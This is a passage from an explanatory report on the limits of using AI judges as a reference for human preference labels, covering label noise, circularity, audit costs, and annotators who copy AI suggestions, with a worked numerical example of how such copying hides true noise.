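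They tested how noise in the reference affects their results by flipping up to 10% of its labels at random, which raised the correlation in their main panel only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were right on only about 63% of pairs, and errors in the reference have a much larger effect when judges are accurate. The similar figures show that when several capable AI judges contradict a human label, their agreement alone isn't enough to tell who made the mistake, though they don't prove that the reference was wrong on 5% of pairs.

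Comparing the AI judge with human labels can't show how often the judge is wrong either. When human labels count as the truth, as in the Chatbot Arena comparison by Chen and colleagues, the judge's error rates measure its disagreement with people, as Choi and colleagues point out. Using the same judge to audit the human labels would then be circular.

Even with accurate human labels, an AI judge may not save much work. Choi and colleagues studied 56 pairs, each consisting of an AI judge and a model whose text answers it marked. Estimating the judge's error rates would have taken fewer human labels than checking the model's answers directly in only six pairs. One judge was right 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many labels as a direct check. These figures probably overstate the number of labels needed with a judge, because they rely on the inversion formula, which uses audit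 data less efficiently than the alternatives described earlier.

AI judges are least useful as a reference when annotators use AI themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations, some after seeing an AI model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's. The model's performance looked much better when measured against the assisted labels than against labels from unassisted people.

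Suppose an AI judge errs on 10% of pairs, and annotators copy its verdict on 30% of pairs and make independent errors on 20% of the rest. The true noise rate is 17%, and the labels disagree with the AI on 18.2% of pairs. A developer who corrected for the AI's known error rate, but assumed its errors were independent of the annotators', would estimate only about 10% noise. Using a human auditor who consulted the same AI would lead to a similar underestimate.

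The developer could detect the copying using pairs with answer keys. In this example, annotators would err on 44% of the pairs that the AI gets wrong but only 14% of those it gets right. Pairs that are hard for both people and AI would also create a gap in error rates, so the developer should compare the observed gap with the gap for annotators who have no access to AI tools.
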